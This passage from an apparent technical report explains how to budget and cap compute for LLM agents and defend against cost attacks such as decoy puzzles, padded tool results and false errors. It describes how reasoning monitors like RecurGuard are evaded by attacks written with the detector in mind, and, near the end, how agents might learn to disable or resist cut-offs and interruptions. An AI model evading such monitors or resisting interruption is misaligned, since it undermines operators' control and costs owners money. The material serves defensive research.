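| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 40% |

As the exams grew longer, the models concentrated more on the early questions. Point values had almost no effect. The models used more tokens on harder questions, but they rarely considered difficulty when choosing what to work on first. They seem to have discovered that a question was hard only by working on it.

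To compare these choices with a good solution to the knapsack problem, Fan and colleagues also gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. They used the results to estimate how many tokens each question needed and whether the model could solve it. In ten-question exams with random point values, the questions that models worked on overlapped by 59% with those offering the most points per token, the same as chance would produce. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. About 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed under the much higher limit. Each estimate comes from one attempt, so some of those questions may have been solvable.

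Telling the models to plan their allocation helped them reach more questions but not choose better ones. In the 20-question exams, the open models seriously attempted 54% of the questions, up from 40%. They still worked mostly in order, and the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

Five of the seven models are small open ones, and the other two are versions of DeepSeek-V4, so the strongest current models may do better. The pattern also appeared outside mathematics. When four of the models had to predict the output of short programs, they followed the printed order almost perfectly.

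### Plans made in advance

The exam models could revise their choices as they worked. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, instead asked models to commit to a plan before starting, listing which problems to attempt, in what order and with how many tokens each. They tested 20 models in 30 configurations on mathematics, science, programming and general expert knowledge, usually with about 30 problems at a time. In the main test, the budget was half of what the model had used to attempt all the problems. They scored each plan as follows:

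score = (problems solved − random order) / (best possible − random order)

A plan scores 0 if it does as well as working in random order, and 1 if it does as well as a plan made with full knowledge of every cost and outcome. If random order would solve 10 problems and the best plan would solve 20, a plan that solves 11 scores 0.1 and one that solves 4 scores −0.6.

Plans scored 0.10 on average when the token allocations were only advisory and −0.60 when they were binding. A binding allocation that is too small earns nothing and still uses its share of the budget, while one that is too large takes tokens from other problems.

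Most of the loss in score came from poor allocations. With the choice and order of problems unchanged, equal shares closed 57% of the gap between the two scores, and giving each problem its measured compute use plus 20% closed 89%. The loss persisted even when the model had already solved every problem in the set.

The scoring somewhat understates how well binding plans perform because it replays recorded attempts, so a model gets no credit if it would have written less under a smaller limit. The random order used for comparison also has no limits on individual problems. Even so, an owner who has measured compute use on similar tasks should divide the budget based on those measurements instead of the model's own allocations.

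### Training a model to skip

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to make these decisions while working through three mathematics problems in a fixed order. Before each problem, the model predicted whether a solution would take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or chose to skip the problem. In the first stage of training, it learned from correct solutions labelled with their actual length and from problems it had repeatedly failed, labelled "skip". In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, its output was cut off at 1,024 tokens in total for the three problems. The model earned a point only if its answer was correct and its length prediction was in the right range.

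The paper's headline gain of 417% applies to tests with 512 tokens and the harder problems placed early. In those tests, the trained model averaged 0.93 correct answers out of three, compared with 0.18 for the same base model using TALE-EP, a prompting method that estimates how many tokens a problem needs without extra training. With 1,024 tokens, the trained model averaged 1.12 and the best untrained method 0.49, a gain of about 130%.

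Some of this gain comes from training under a limit rather than from predicting token use. A version trained in two similar stages without the predictions did slightly better at 1,024 tokens, with 1.19 correct answers, but worse at 512, with 0.68. The predictions seem most useful when the budget is tighter than in training. The model can't change the order of the problems or return to one it has skipped, and Zhao and colleagues didn't train it to weigh different point values.

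### Starving the rest of the queue

If an agent works through items in order, whoever places the first one can use up the budget for the rest. The item only has to take a long time, like the decoys Kumar and colleagues planted. It doesn't need to contain instructions or produce a wrong answer.

In Fan and colleagues' exams, putting hard questions first lowered the two DeepSeek-V4 models' scores by an average of 16 to 19 percentage points when easy questions were worth the most. The open models mostly scored about the same in either order. The hard questions were ordinary ones, and a problem written to waste tokens could do more damage.

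Training a model to skip hard problems reduces the danger that they will use up the shared budget. In Zhao and colleagues' 512-token tests, the base model scored 73% lower when hard problems came early than when easy ones came first, while the trained model scored 14% lower. But a model that decides from a problem's text can misjudge how much compute it will need, and an attacker can write a problem that looks short but takes a lot of compute. A per-task limit enforced by the harness doesn't depend on the model's estimate.

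### Equal shares, shares by value and reserves

Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens for 20 tickets. The first is a decoy that it can never finish. Of the other 19, ten need 3,000 tokens each and nine need 7,000 each. If the agent takes the tickets in order with no limit on each, it uses the whole budget on the decoy and finishes none.

If each ticket gets an equal share of 5,000 tokens, the ten that need the fewest finish and leave 20,000 tokens unused. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) recommends returning unused tokens to a common pool. If the harness can pause and resume work, it can then give 2,000 more tokens to each of the ten unfinished tickets. Nine of them finish, and the tenth, the decoy, has used only 7,000 tokens.

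Giving each ticket an equal share fails if the attacker can submit many tickets. With 21 decoys and the same 19 honest tickets, each share is 2,500 tokens and no honest ticket finishes. Dividing the budget among senders first, then among each sender's tickets, prevents this because the attacker's 21 tickets together get only one sender's share. This works only if attackers can't easily create more accounts.

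Shares can also be too small to be useful. In the three-task example at the start of this section, both equal shares and shares in proportion to points leave every task unfinished:

| How the agent divides 10,000 tokens | Tasks finished | Points |
|---|---|---|
| In order | First | 5 |
| Equal shares | None | 0 |
| Shares in proportion to points | None | 0 |
| Full funding, most points per token first | Second and third | 9 |

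A task's value is more useful for deciding whether it gets any compute than for deciding how much it gets. The owner should set these values, because senders who can mark their own tickets urgent can move them to the front.

The evidence on equal shares is mixed. On five-question exams where harder questions carried more points, Fan and colleagues' models scored 2.6 percentage points higher when they divided the budget themselves than when each question got an equal share. On 20-question exams of the same kind, they scored 5 percentage points lower when they divided it themselves. The equal split had an additional advantage in this test, because the model then saw each question by itself. Equal shares are probably a good default for long queues of similar tasks.

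Ye and Tan also suggest holding back 10% to 15% of the budget for coordination and unexpected needs. A reserve can cover an important late task or writing up the results, but it leaves less for the other tasks. In the three-task example, a 10% reserve leaves 9,000 tokens, just enough for the best pair. A 15% reserve leaves 8,500, which is too few for that pair, so the agent's maximum score falls from 9 points to 5.

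### Budgets for child agents

An agent that hands work to child agents has to divide its budget among them. If each child gets a new allowance, the total grows with every child. In the earlier example of an agent with 50 calls, taking each child's allowance out of its parent's would keep the maximum for the whole group at $55.

The rule, which *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) states for trees of agents, applies to every parent:

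parent's own use + total of its children's budgets ≤ parent's budget

If every task's own use plus the allocations to its children stays within that task's budget, no number of children or retries can take the total above the original budget. A program can check the planned allocations before the first model call. The harness must also enforce them, because otherwise a child could use more than it was given.

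Software for running agents has begun to include such rules. *L3M* (2026) treats a child's budget as a loan and rejects any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget. *Concordat* (2026) subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's, but an early version accepted negative amounts. A parent with 10,000 tokens could have given a child −5,000 and been left with 15,000.

A child can also overshoot its budget during a single call. In Ye and Tan's 50 tests of a three-agent research team, the allocations never exceeded the total, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. Their software gets a call's token count only after the call ends. *Concordat* limits this problem by capping each response at the number of tokens remaining.

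Returning a child's apparently unused budget can also cause overspending. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe two workers that are each allowed to make one payment. Worker B pays. Worker A also sends a payment, but the confirmation gets lost, so the system treats A as failed and refunds its allowance. B uses the refund to pay again, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments when only two were allowed. The system should keep A's allowance reserved until it confirms whether the payment went through.

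### Sharing a service between users

A provider whose users share its computers faces the same problem. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that most systems serve requests in order of arrival, so one client who sends many requests can delay everybody else. Limiting requests per minute helps, but it turns clients away even when the computers are idle, and it counts a 200-token request the same as a 2,000-token one.

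Their alternative, the Virtual Token Counter, counts the tokens each client has used, usually giving output tokens more weight than input tokens. When there is room for another request, the scheduler takes one from the waiting client with the lowest total. If a client returns after a quiet period, the scheduler raises its total to at least the lowest among those waiting, so clients can't save up unused turns. A provider can also give some clients a larger share, such as those that pay more.

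Sheng and colleagues prove that if two clients always have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive stays below a fixed limit, however long this continues. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, attackers took most of the computing time. With the counter, an attacker who is one of ten constantly busy clients would get only about a tenth of the service. As with tickets, an attacker with many accounts would get many shares. The method also doesn't limit a client's total compute, because the client can use any idle capacity.

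Later work questions whether tokens are the right measure. *Equinox* (2025) points out that many short requests can load a server differently from a few long ones with the same total, and it keeps separate counters for users and for computing resources. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justitia*, measure how much memory a request occupies and for how long. For p input tokens and d output tokens, the cost is:

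pd + d²/2

For a request with 1,000 input tokens, increasing the output from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 makes the load 40 times as large by this measure. Counting tokens alone can therefore greatly understate the load from an attack that prolongs reasoning.

*Justitia* also serves agents in the order it estimates they would finish if all of them shared the computers equally, giving each as much capacity as it can use. In a test with two agents, this reduced the average completion time from 210 seconds to 166 without delaying either one. In larger tests, the average was 57.5% lower than with the Virtual Token Counter, and 8% of agents finished later, by less than 10% on average.

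The order depends on predictions of how much compute each agent will need, which a small neural network makes from the words in the agent's input. An attacker could probably exploit this with a request that looks small but runs for a long time, especially because *Justitia* doesn't interrupt a model call once it has started.

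## Setting, enforcing and monitoring limits from outside the agent

Dividing a budget helps only if each task stays within its share, and an agent can't reliably enforce that itself. It tends to underestimate how many tokens it needs, and it reads material that an attacker may have written. If it can run programs, it might change its own token count, either by mistake or by following a planted instruction. Software that the agent can't alter therefore has to keep the count, and every call has to pass through that software.

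Bounded Autonomy, a system built by Chen and colleagues, puts a gateway between the agent and the services it uses. Only the gateway holds the passwords for the model and the tools, so the agent can't go around it. The gateway counts every model call, including calls for planning and recovery. The system's guarantees hold only if attackers can't get into the gateway and the model's provider enforces the maximum output on each call.

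The owner also has to divide the job into a fixed set of subtasks before work starts. The agent decides how to do each one, but it can't create new subtasks with budgets of their own. A subtask counts as finished when the owner's records show the result, such as a refund in the order database. A tool result containing the word "completed" doesn't mark it as finished. When a subtask ends, the system replaces its conversation with a short list of facts, so later calls don't have to include long tool results. This arrangement suits routine customer service better than open-ended research, where nobody can list the subtasks in advance.

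### Setting a limit from ordinary runs

An owner can base a limit on how much compute ordinary tasks have used. In the simplest version, the agent runs 19 such tasks and the limit is the most that any of them used. If a 20th task comes from the same mix, each of the 20 is equally likely to use the most, so the new task has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the limit.

More generally, suppose the owner will accept a share *a* of honest tasks reaching the limit and has measured n tasks. The owner sorts the results from smallest to largest and uses number:

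ℓ = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With *a* at 0.05 and 18 tasks, the formula gives 19, and there is no 19th result to use. The method therefore needs at least 19 tasks, and larger samples make the limit less dependent on a single extreme run:

| Ordinary tasks measured | Result that sets the limit |
|---|---|
| 18 or fewer | None available |
| 19 | The largest |
| 39 | The second largest |
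| 99 | The fifth largest |

Chen and colleagues use the formula as one step in a longer procedure. They first measure how much credit each subtask needed, which can be more than it used. If a subtask makes two calls that each reserve 12,000 tokens and use 9,000, it uses 18,000 tokens. But it needs 21,000 of credit, because it must still be able to reserve 12,000 after the first call has used 9,000.

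They then take the largest subtask in each task and set a baseline at the 95th percentile of those figures. Next, they measure how far each task's largest subtask was above or below a baseline calculated from other tasks. They use the formula to select one of these differences and add it to the baseline. Adding a 2% margin gives the limit, which they raise if it wouldn't cover the subtask's first call. They claim no finite-sample guarantee, so setting *a* to 0.05 doesn't promise that only 5% of honest subtasks will reach the limit.

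The procedure cannot set a limit if the agent fails more than about 5% of the measured tasks, because each failed task counts as infinitely large. The agents in the paper's main tests failed 17% to 24% of ordinary tasks before any limits applied, so an owner with a similar agent may need to repeat runs or accept a larger *a*. The formula also requires at least 19 tasks for setting limits. One of the paper's five groups of tasks had only three, so its results provide little evidence about this method.

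All subtasks of the same kind of job get nearly the same limit, based on the largest subtasks. An attacker who targets an easy subtask can waste the compute it is allowed but doesn't need. Measuring each type of subtask separately would reduce that waste but would require at least 19 runs of each type.

### Reserving tokens before each call

If software checks the token count only after a call, the tokens have already been used, as happened in Ye and Tan's tests. The gateway instead adds the input token count to the maximum output to get the most a call could use. It reserves that amount before sending the call, then deducts the actual use and returns the rest. If the account can't cover the reservation, the gateway doesn't send the call.

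At every moment, five accounts add up to the total budget:

total = spent + reserved + subtask allowances + unallocated + recovery

Suppose a job has 200,000 tokens. The owner puts 40,000 into a recovery pool and gives 50,000 to one subtask. The subtask then makes a call that reserves 12,000 tokens and uses 9,000, so 3,000 return to its allowance:

| Step | Spent | Reserved | Subtask | Unallocated | Recovery | Total |
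|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Fund the subtask | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 110,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Reserve for the call | 0 | 12,000 | 38,000 | 110,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Charge the actual use | 9,000 | 0 | 41,000 | 110,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |

When the subtask finishes, its unused tokens go back to the unallocated account. If the agent restarts, changes its plan or takes a new name before then, it still has only 41,000 tokens, because the allowance belongs to the subtask and the gateway grants it only once.

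When calls run in parallel, the gateway needs to reserve tokens for each call rather than only check the balance. If two calls each need 12,000 tokens and the account holds 15,000, both pass a check and together they can use 24,000. With a reservation, the first call lowers the balance to 3,000 and the gateway refuses the second. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, also distinguishes a check that holds nothing from a lasting reservation.

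If a reply never arrives, the call's token use may be unknown. *Agent libOS* then charges the full reservation unless a better measurement is available, while *Bounded Autonomy* keeps the tokens reserved until it can establish what happened. Both methods protect the cap, though they may stop legitimate work early. *Token Budgets* points out that even correct bookkeeping keeps usage under a cap only if the estimate made before each call is high enough. For example, an estimate that left out hidden reasoning would let the agent exceed the cap.

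Reserving for the worst case leaves some tokens idle. In the tests of Bounded Autonomy, one model could write up to 32,000 tokens per call, so an agent with 30,000 tokens left couldn't make even a short call. *Concordat* avoids this by reducing the maximum response to whatever remains. Bounded Autonomy doesn't allow that, so the agent can't use its last tokens, but its output limit isn't unexpectedly shortened.

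Tool calls may use no model tokens, so they need separate limits. Chen and colleagues allowed 100 model calls and 400 tool calls per job, with at most two minutes for each tool call and 35 minutes for the whole job. They also limited the size of tool results. If an agent's tools charge money, as the accounting agent's may have done, its owner would also need a budget in dollars.

### A recovery pool that can't be refilled

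A subtask that reaches its limit may be close to finishing. But if every failure brought a new allowance, an attacker could make the agent waste more tokens by causing it to fail. Bounded Autonomy therefore takes the tokens for all retries after an interruption from one recovery pool, which nothing can refill. In the tests, the pool held 10% of the total budget and allowed three attempts per job, no matter how many subtasks failed.

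Before each attempt, the system checks what the interrupted work had already done. If a refund went through, the system keeps it. If the refund definitely didn't go through, the system may retry it, but it won't retry when it can't establish the outcome. The agent then continues with a new context built from verified facts, without the material the gateway has isolated.

In the ledger example, an attacker who keeps making one subtask fail can waste at most 90,000 tokens, which is the subtask's allowance of 50,000 plus the whole recovery pool of 40,000. The other 110,000 remain for other subtasks, although any that depend on the failed one can't start.

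### Results under attack

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for businesses such as airlines and shops. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but no token budgets, gateway or recovery pool. Without an attack, the limits made little difference overall. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent with limits completed 86% of tasks and the one without them completed 83%.

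The table gives the results for Qwen at the strongest level of each attack. Extra tokens are those above the unprotected agent's normal use.

| Attack | Tokens without limits | Tokens with limits | Reduction | Share of extra tokens prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 96% |
| Misleading text added to the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 65% |
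| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 29% |

The limits worked best against oversized tool results, where success was only three percentage points lower than without them. The paper doesn't compare the full system with a simple cap on the size of tool results, which might have prevented much of the same waste.

Against the strongest context attack, the agent completed 43% of tasks with the limits and 57% without them. The owner spent less with the limits because the agent finished less work. The agent used about 495,000 tokens per completed task with the limits and 482,000 without.

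The limits saved little partly because the false errors added relatively few tokens. Success was 48% with the limits and 43% without, a difference of about six tasks. The attack injected at most four errors per task, so the test didn't measure what the limits would save if a tool never stopped failing, which is the case where a hard limit should help most.

Recovery had a much larger effect on success. These figures average all levels of each attack:

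| Attack | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Recovery tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text added to the context | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| Oversized tool result | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| False timeout errors | 31% | 55% | 32% |

### When the attacker wants the agent to reach its cap

Without recovery, the limits kept the bill down but left most tasks unfinished. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a choice between two harms, since an attacker can use up a session's budget and interrupt the task, but without a budget the bill keeps growing. A cap therefore turns a cost attack into a denial of service, and a lower cap makes the service easier to interrupt.

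In one study, tools returned padded results and encouraged the agent to keep calling them. The most expensive ordinary session cost 2.5 cents, while the most expensive attack cost $3.40. A cap of 10 cents per session would have stopped 51 of the 69 attack sessions for which prices were calculated, but the other 18 stayed below it. An attacker who knows the cap can still make every session cost up to four times as much as the most expensive ordinary one, so the owner also needs a limit for each sender and each day.

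Shortening old tool results saves money without stopping the task. Keeping them in full raised the average session cost by 21% to 36%. On 12 tasks that needed earlier results, one model completed ten and another eleven when the software compressed those results, but each completed only two when the software deleted them.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 95 randomly chosen public projects that connect tools to agents. Only 17 had at least one of four basic safeguards, which were limits on prompt size, context growth, repeated calls and total spending, and only one project limited spending. The application running an agent may set its own limits, so these figures don't show that most agents lack them, but an owner shouldn't assume that a tool comes with any.

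An account-wide spending cap protects the owner's money if the limits on individual jobs fail. The cap has to block further spending, so a prepaid balance that refills automatically doesn't count as one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes a wallet that added $1,000 from a card whenever it was empty. Its owner was Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, and he noticed the spending by chance at dinner. Many of his employees need approval to exceed their spending limits, but he had no limit.

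The period of the cap also matters. With a cap of $3,000 a month, one runaway agent can spend it all on the first day and leave its owner without service for the rest of the month. A daily cap of $150 limits the loss to that day's allowance, though it would also interrupt a legitimate job that needed $200. An approval step can let such a job continue, as long as the agent can't approve its own request.

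### Detecting waste before the limit

A limit high enough for hard tasks lets an agent waste a lot of compute on easy ones. A monitor is meant to end a bad run before it reaches the limit, using signs that the agent is repeating itself or has strayed from its task.

Monitoring tool calls takes the least compute of the ways to detect a runaway agent. Bounded Autonomy's gateway checks recent calls for identical requests, repeated errors of the same kind and a lack of change in the owner's records, all without a language model. Such a check could have stopped the accounting agent long before its 15,000th call. An attacker can evade the test for identical requests by making the agent vary them slightly. The test for changes in the records is harder to evade but, like other outside checks, can stop legitimate work that has no visible result yet.

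Text length is another simple sign. Aziz and Kibria (2026), in *RecurGuard*, tested a limit set at the 99th percentile of ordinary answers to short factual questions. It caught every attack that used an unrelated decoy puzzle, but it also flagged 69% of honest answers to programming problems. A second length rule flagged 80% of them. Those thresholds came from much shorter answers, so the result is mainly a warning against using one length limit for different kinds of work.

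Their own monitor, RecurGuard, follows the meaning of the model's reasoning. It divides the text into chunks of 64 words and converts each into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get a high similarity score. The most useful signal is:

progress = similarity to the user's question − highest similarity to any earlier chunk

A chunk with a similarity of 0.1 to the question and 0.9 to an earlier chunk scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, below the alarm threshold of −0.738. A summary of a news article may also have little in common with the short request for it, but each chunk covers something new, so its score stays higher. RecurGuard also checks whether the chunk resembles many recent ones and whether the text has stopped covering new ground. It ends the run if all three signs appear in three chunks in a row.

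On a small version of DeepSeek-R1, each detected puzzle attack used about 92% fewer output tokens than it would have without the monitor. Aziz and Kibria took the unrelated puzzle and the coded question in this table from earlier work, and designed the other two attacks to avoid detection:

| Attack | Output compared with normal | RecurGuard detects | Length limit detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated puzzle | 22.8× | 99% | 100% |
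| Question in a code the model must decipher | 22.5× | 92% | 100% |
| Puzzle in the question's vocabulary | 11.9× | 21% | 94% |
| Filler that stays on the user's task | 2.2× | 0% | 3% |

An attacker who knows how RecurGuard works can therefore evade it most of the time and still make the output nearly twelve times as long. The length limit catches most of those attacks, so the two methods work better together, provided the limit suits the task.

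The monitor also needs access to the reasoning. It detected only 17% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows a summary of its reasoning, and it can't work when a provider hides the reasoning completely. A fallback that compared the final answer with the question caught all 30 attacks on Sonnet, but only after the model had used the tokens. In a separate test, the fallback wrongly flagged 89% of honest summaries.

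### Predicting loops

Someone who runs an open model can also monitor its hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the hidden states of looping and normal text. It gives each sentence a score x, and the monitor keeps a running total S:

S<sub>new</sub> = the larger of 0 and S<sub>old</sub> + x − r

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. One unusual sentence barely changes the total, but a long series of high scores raises it. If the total stays above a threshold for several sentences, the monitor predicts a loop.

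Across eight models, the monitor predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before word-for-word repetition began. It raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of runs that didn't loop. Triggering it on a single high total caught more loops but increased the false alarm rate to between 40% and 62%.

The method doesn't cover loops of digits, since some calculations require repeated digits. On commercial services, only the provider could use the method, because customers don't have access to hidden states.

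### Screening requests and documents

A filter could remove an attack before the model starts work. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source guardrails, which look for harmful requests and planted instructions. None flagged their decoys, probably because a mathematics puzzle doesn't break any content rule.

They also had another model, GPT-4o, remove irrelevant parts of the retrieved text. This eliminated the extra reasoning when the decoy fitted the surrounding text, but accuracy fell from 60% to either 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). When the decoy was generic, the model still used about six times as many reasoning tokens and got no answers right. Paraphrasing the text worked better. With the generic decoy, it cut reasoning to half the normal amount, and accuracy was 50%. With the fitted decoy, it left a 1.5-fold increase in reasoning, and accuracy was 40%.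 The reported accuracy without a defence was 60% before the attack and 100% during it, so the samples were probably very small.

They also suggest setting the reasoning limit based on the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside text, so that a planted document can't raise it. This would fail on a legitimate question whose difficulty only becomes clear from the document.

Screening works even less well when the request itself is the attack. In tests of the puzzle-writing model ReasoningBomb, one filter checked each prompt and another read the first 2,000 tokens of the response. Together they flagged only 1.6% of its puzzles, barely more than the 1.1% of legitimate competition math problems they flagged. The same filters caught every prompt from two older attacks, one that used meaningless text and one that used very long prompts.

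### False alarms on hard tasks

Even a small false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If a share π of runs are bad, and a monitor detects a share D of them and wrongly flags a share F of the others, the proportion of its alarms that are correct is:

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The table assumes that 1% of runs are bad and uses the detection and false-alarm rates from the tests above.

| Monitor | Bad runs detected | Honest runs flagged | Alarms that are correct |
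|---|---|---|---|
| RecurGuard, on programming | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| Loop prediction, lowest false-alarm rate | 74% | 24% | 3% |
| Length limit from short answers, on programming | 100% | 69% | 1.4% |

Whether to stop a run after an alarm depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a correct stop saves 20,000 output tokens, worth 44 cents at Opus 5.5's price, and a wrong one loses a task worth $1. Stopping pays only if more than 69% of alarms are correct. At RecurGuard's detection and false-alarm rates, at least 2.2% of runs must be bad for that to happen. Below that level, the alarm should trigger something less harmful, such as running the owner's tests for progress or pausing the job for a person to review.

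These rates may be too optimistic for hard tasks. RecurGuard's false-alarm tests used short factual questions, school mathematics, programming exercises and news summaries, but no tasks where a model legitimately needs tens of thousands of tokens and returns to the same idea many times. The loop predictor was tested on hard problems, and for most models it wrongly flagged at least a quarter of the runs that didn't loop. Monitors may therefore be most likely to cut off users whose legitimate tasks are hardest.

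An owner can set the alarm threshold from a sample of hard, legitimate tasks, using the same formula as for token limits. For a 1% false-alarm rate on such tasks, the sample must contain at least 99. If the threshold misses too many attacks, the hard limit still caps the compute each attack can waste.

### A test plan

An owner should test the complete system, because a gateway, monitor and recovery pool that each work alone may fail when combined. Each test needs a comparison run without the new limits, in a safe copy of the system with a fixed spending cap.

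| Test | What to run | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | Honest tasks of every kind, including the hardest, singly and in parallel | Success, share of tasks stopped and cost per completed task |
| Faults | Damaged records, tools that always fail and tools that fail once | Calls before the agent stops, and whether it still retries temporary faults |
| Cost attacks | Long puzzles, decoy documents, oversized tool results and tools that always ask for another step | Extra tokens, success and effect on other tasks |
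| Attacks on the limits | Sessions that stay just below each cap, many small requests and false requests to hurry | Total cost per sender and per day, and quality of the answers |
| Random stops | Stops at random moments, including after the gateway has sent a call but before the reply arrives | Whether the ledger balances, whether any action happens twice and how much work survives |

Test attacks should keep producing false errors or padded results without a preset end, since the owner needs to know whether the system will stop an attack that continues indefinitely. The person designing them should know the limits and how the monitor works. Aziz and Kibria's detection rate fell from 99% to 21% when they wrote a puzzle with their own detector in mind.

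For ordinary tasks, the owner should report results separately by difficulty. If 95% of the load is easy, a system could stop every hard task and still show a 95% success rate. More runs also give a tighter bound on how often the limits wrongly stop honest hard tasks. If they stop none of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%, but if they stop none of 30, it could be nearly 10%.

After the random stops, the owner should check that the ledger's accounts add up and compare the ledger with the provider's bill, because a ledger can balance and still omit a call that the provider charged for. The owner should repeat the tests whenever the model, the tools or the mix of tasks changes, because the old limits were based on what the previous system needed.

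## Whether budgets make agents resist interruption

An outside limit ends a run whether or not the agent cooperates, but it may also affect what the agent learns. To use its budget well, an agent must anticipate the cut-off, so that it does the most useful work first and writes up its results before the tokens run out. Safe interruptibility, however, requires that interruptions by operators not influence the goals an agent learns. An agent that learns to plan for the end of its budget may also learn to delay it and to avoid other stops.

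A budget is a stop that the agent can predict, and *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) left the problem of predictable stops open. The paper formally defined safe interruptibility, and its agents learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt them again. An agent that knows it will be stopped, for example at 2 a.m. every night, should also prepare for the stop, and Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need "a completely different solution".

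### What a cut-off is worth to the agent

Suppose an agent learns by trial and error and earns a reward of 1 at every step. A discount of 0.9 makes a reward count for 10% less with each step of delay, so an endless run is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Now suppose each step carries a 20% chance of a cut-off, which the agent counts as the end of all reward. It earns 1 now and has an 80% chance of continuing, so the value of continuing is:

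V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V = 1 / (1 − 0.72) = 3.57

If the agent could give up 1 to disable the cut-off, it would have 10 − 1 = 9. That would leave it better off, and it would give up as much as 6.43 to disable the cut-off.

Patient agents gain more from disabling the cut-off. With a discount of 0.5, continuing is worth 1.67 and disabling only 1, so the agent leaves the cut-off alone. Disabling is the better choice at any discount above about 0.69. The incentive can reverse if the agent loses 1 per step instead of earning 1. With a discount of 0.9, continuing is then worth −3.57 with the cut-off and −10 without it, so the agent gains by triggering the cut-off. Training that penalizes every token could have this effect on tasks the agent doesn't expect to solve.

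The result depends on how the training software records a cut-off. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish time limits that belong to the task from limits that only divide training into convenient pieces. Many agents learn by moving their estimate of a state's value towards a target after each step. If r is the reward and s′ the next state, the software can set the target at a cut-off in two ways:

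counted as an ending: target = r

counted as a truncation: target = r + 0.9 × V(s′)

If the software counts cut-offs as endings, a fifth of the targets in the example are 1 and the rest are 1 + 0.9V, so the value is 3.57. If it counts them as truncations, the run still stops, but the agent learns as if the run had continued. Every target is then 1 + 0.9V, and the value is 10. Disabling the cut-off would still leave the agent with 9, so the agent would now lose 1 by disabling it.

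Training an agent to plan as if its run will continue past the cut-off removes its incentive to resist the cut-off, but makes it worse at budgeting. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in another, where each move cost 1 and every run ended after three steps. An agent that could see its remaining time went to the nearest reward if it could reach it and otherwise stayed put. An agent trained to plan past the limit headed for the larger reward however little time it had left. A coding agent trained the second way might start a large rewrite with 2,000 tokens remaining.

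Agents that do plan for the limit can behave badly near the end. A simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward in its last moments to gain distance, and would have fallen if the run had continued. In a driving task, a car could at each step stay in a queue, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of crashing. When the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is the better choice, although a car with plenty of time could wait safely. Similarly, an agent that plans as if nothing matters after its budget runs out has no reason to leave its files in good order, unless its reward depends on their final state.

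### The theory of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in. These interruptions reduce the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which is the opposite of what its designers wanted.

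Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment. An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function, I, determines from the history so far whether to interrupt, for example because an operator has sent a signal. The interruption policy, π<sub>INT</sub>, specifies what the agent does while interrupted, such as standing still. The number θ<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the agent obeys an interruption at time t. If π is the agent's ordinary policy, or rule for choosing actions, its actual behaviour is:

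follow π<sub>INT</sub> with probability θ<sub>t</sub> × I, and follow π otherwise

The ordinary policy π is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some sequence of θ<sub>t</sub> rising to 1 still lets π become optimal for the task without interruptions. The strong version requires the gap between π and the best policy to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero.

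An agent that maximises its reward while taking interruptions into account doesn't meet this definition. In one of the paper's examples, the discount is 0.5, and an agent can earn 1 per step on one route, worth 2 in total, or 0.9 per step on a second, worth 1.8. Operators interrupt it only on the first route. If they succeed at least half the time, that route is worth at most 1.75, so the agent takes the second and is never interrupted.

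Q-learning, a standard learning method, avoids this mistake, while a similar method called Sarsa does not. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and they differ in the target they use after each step:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

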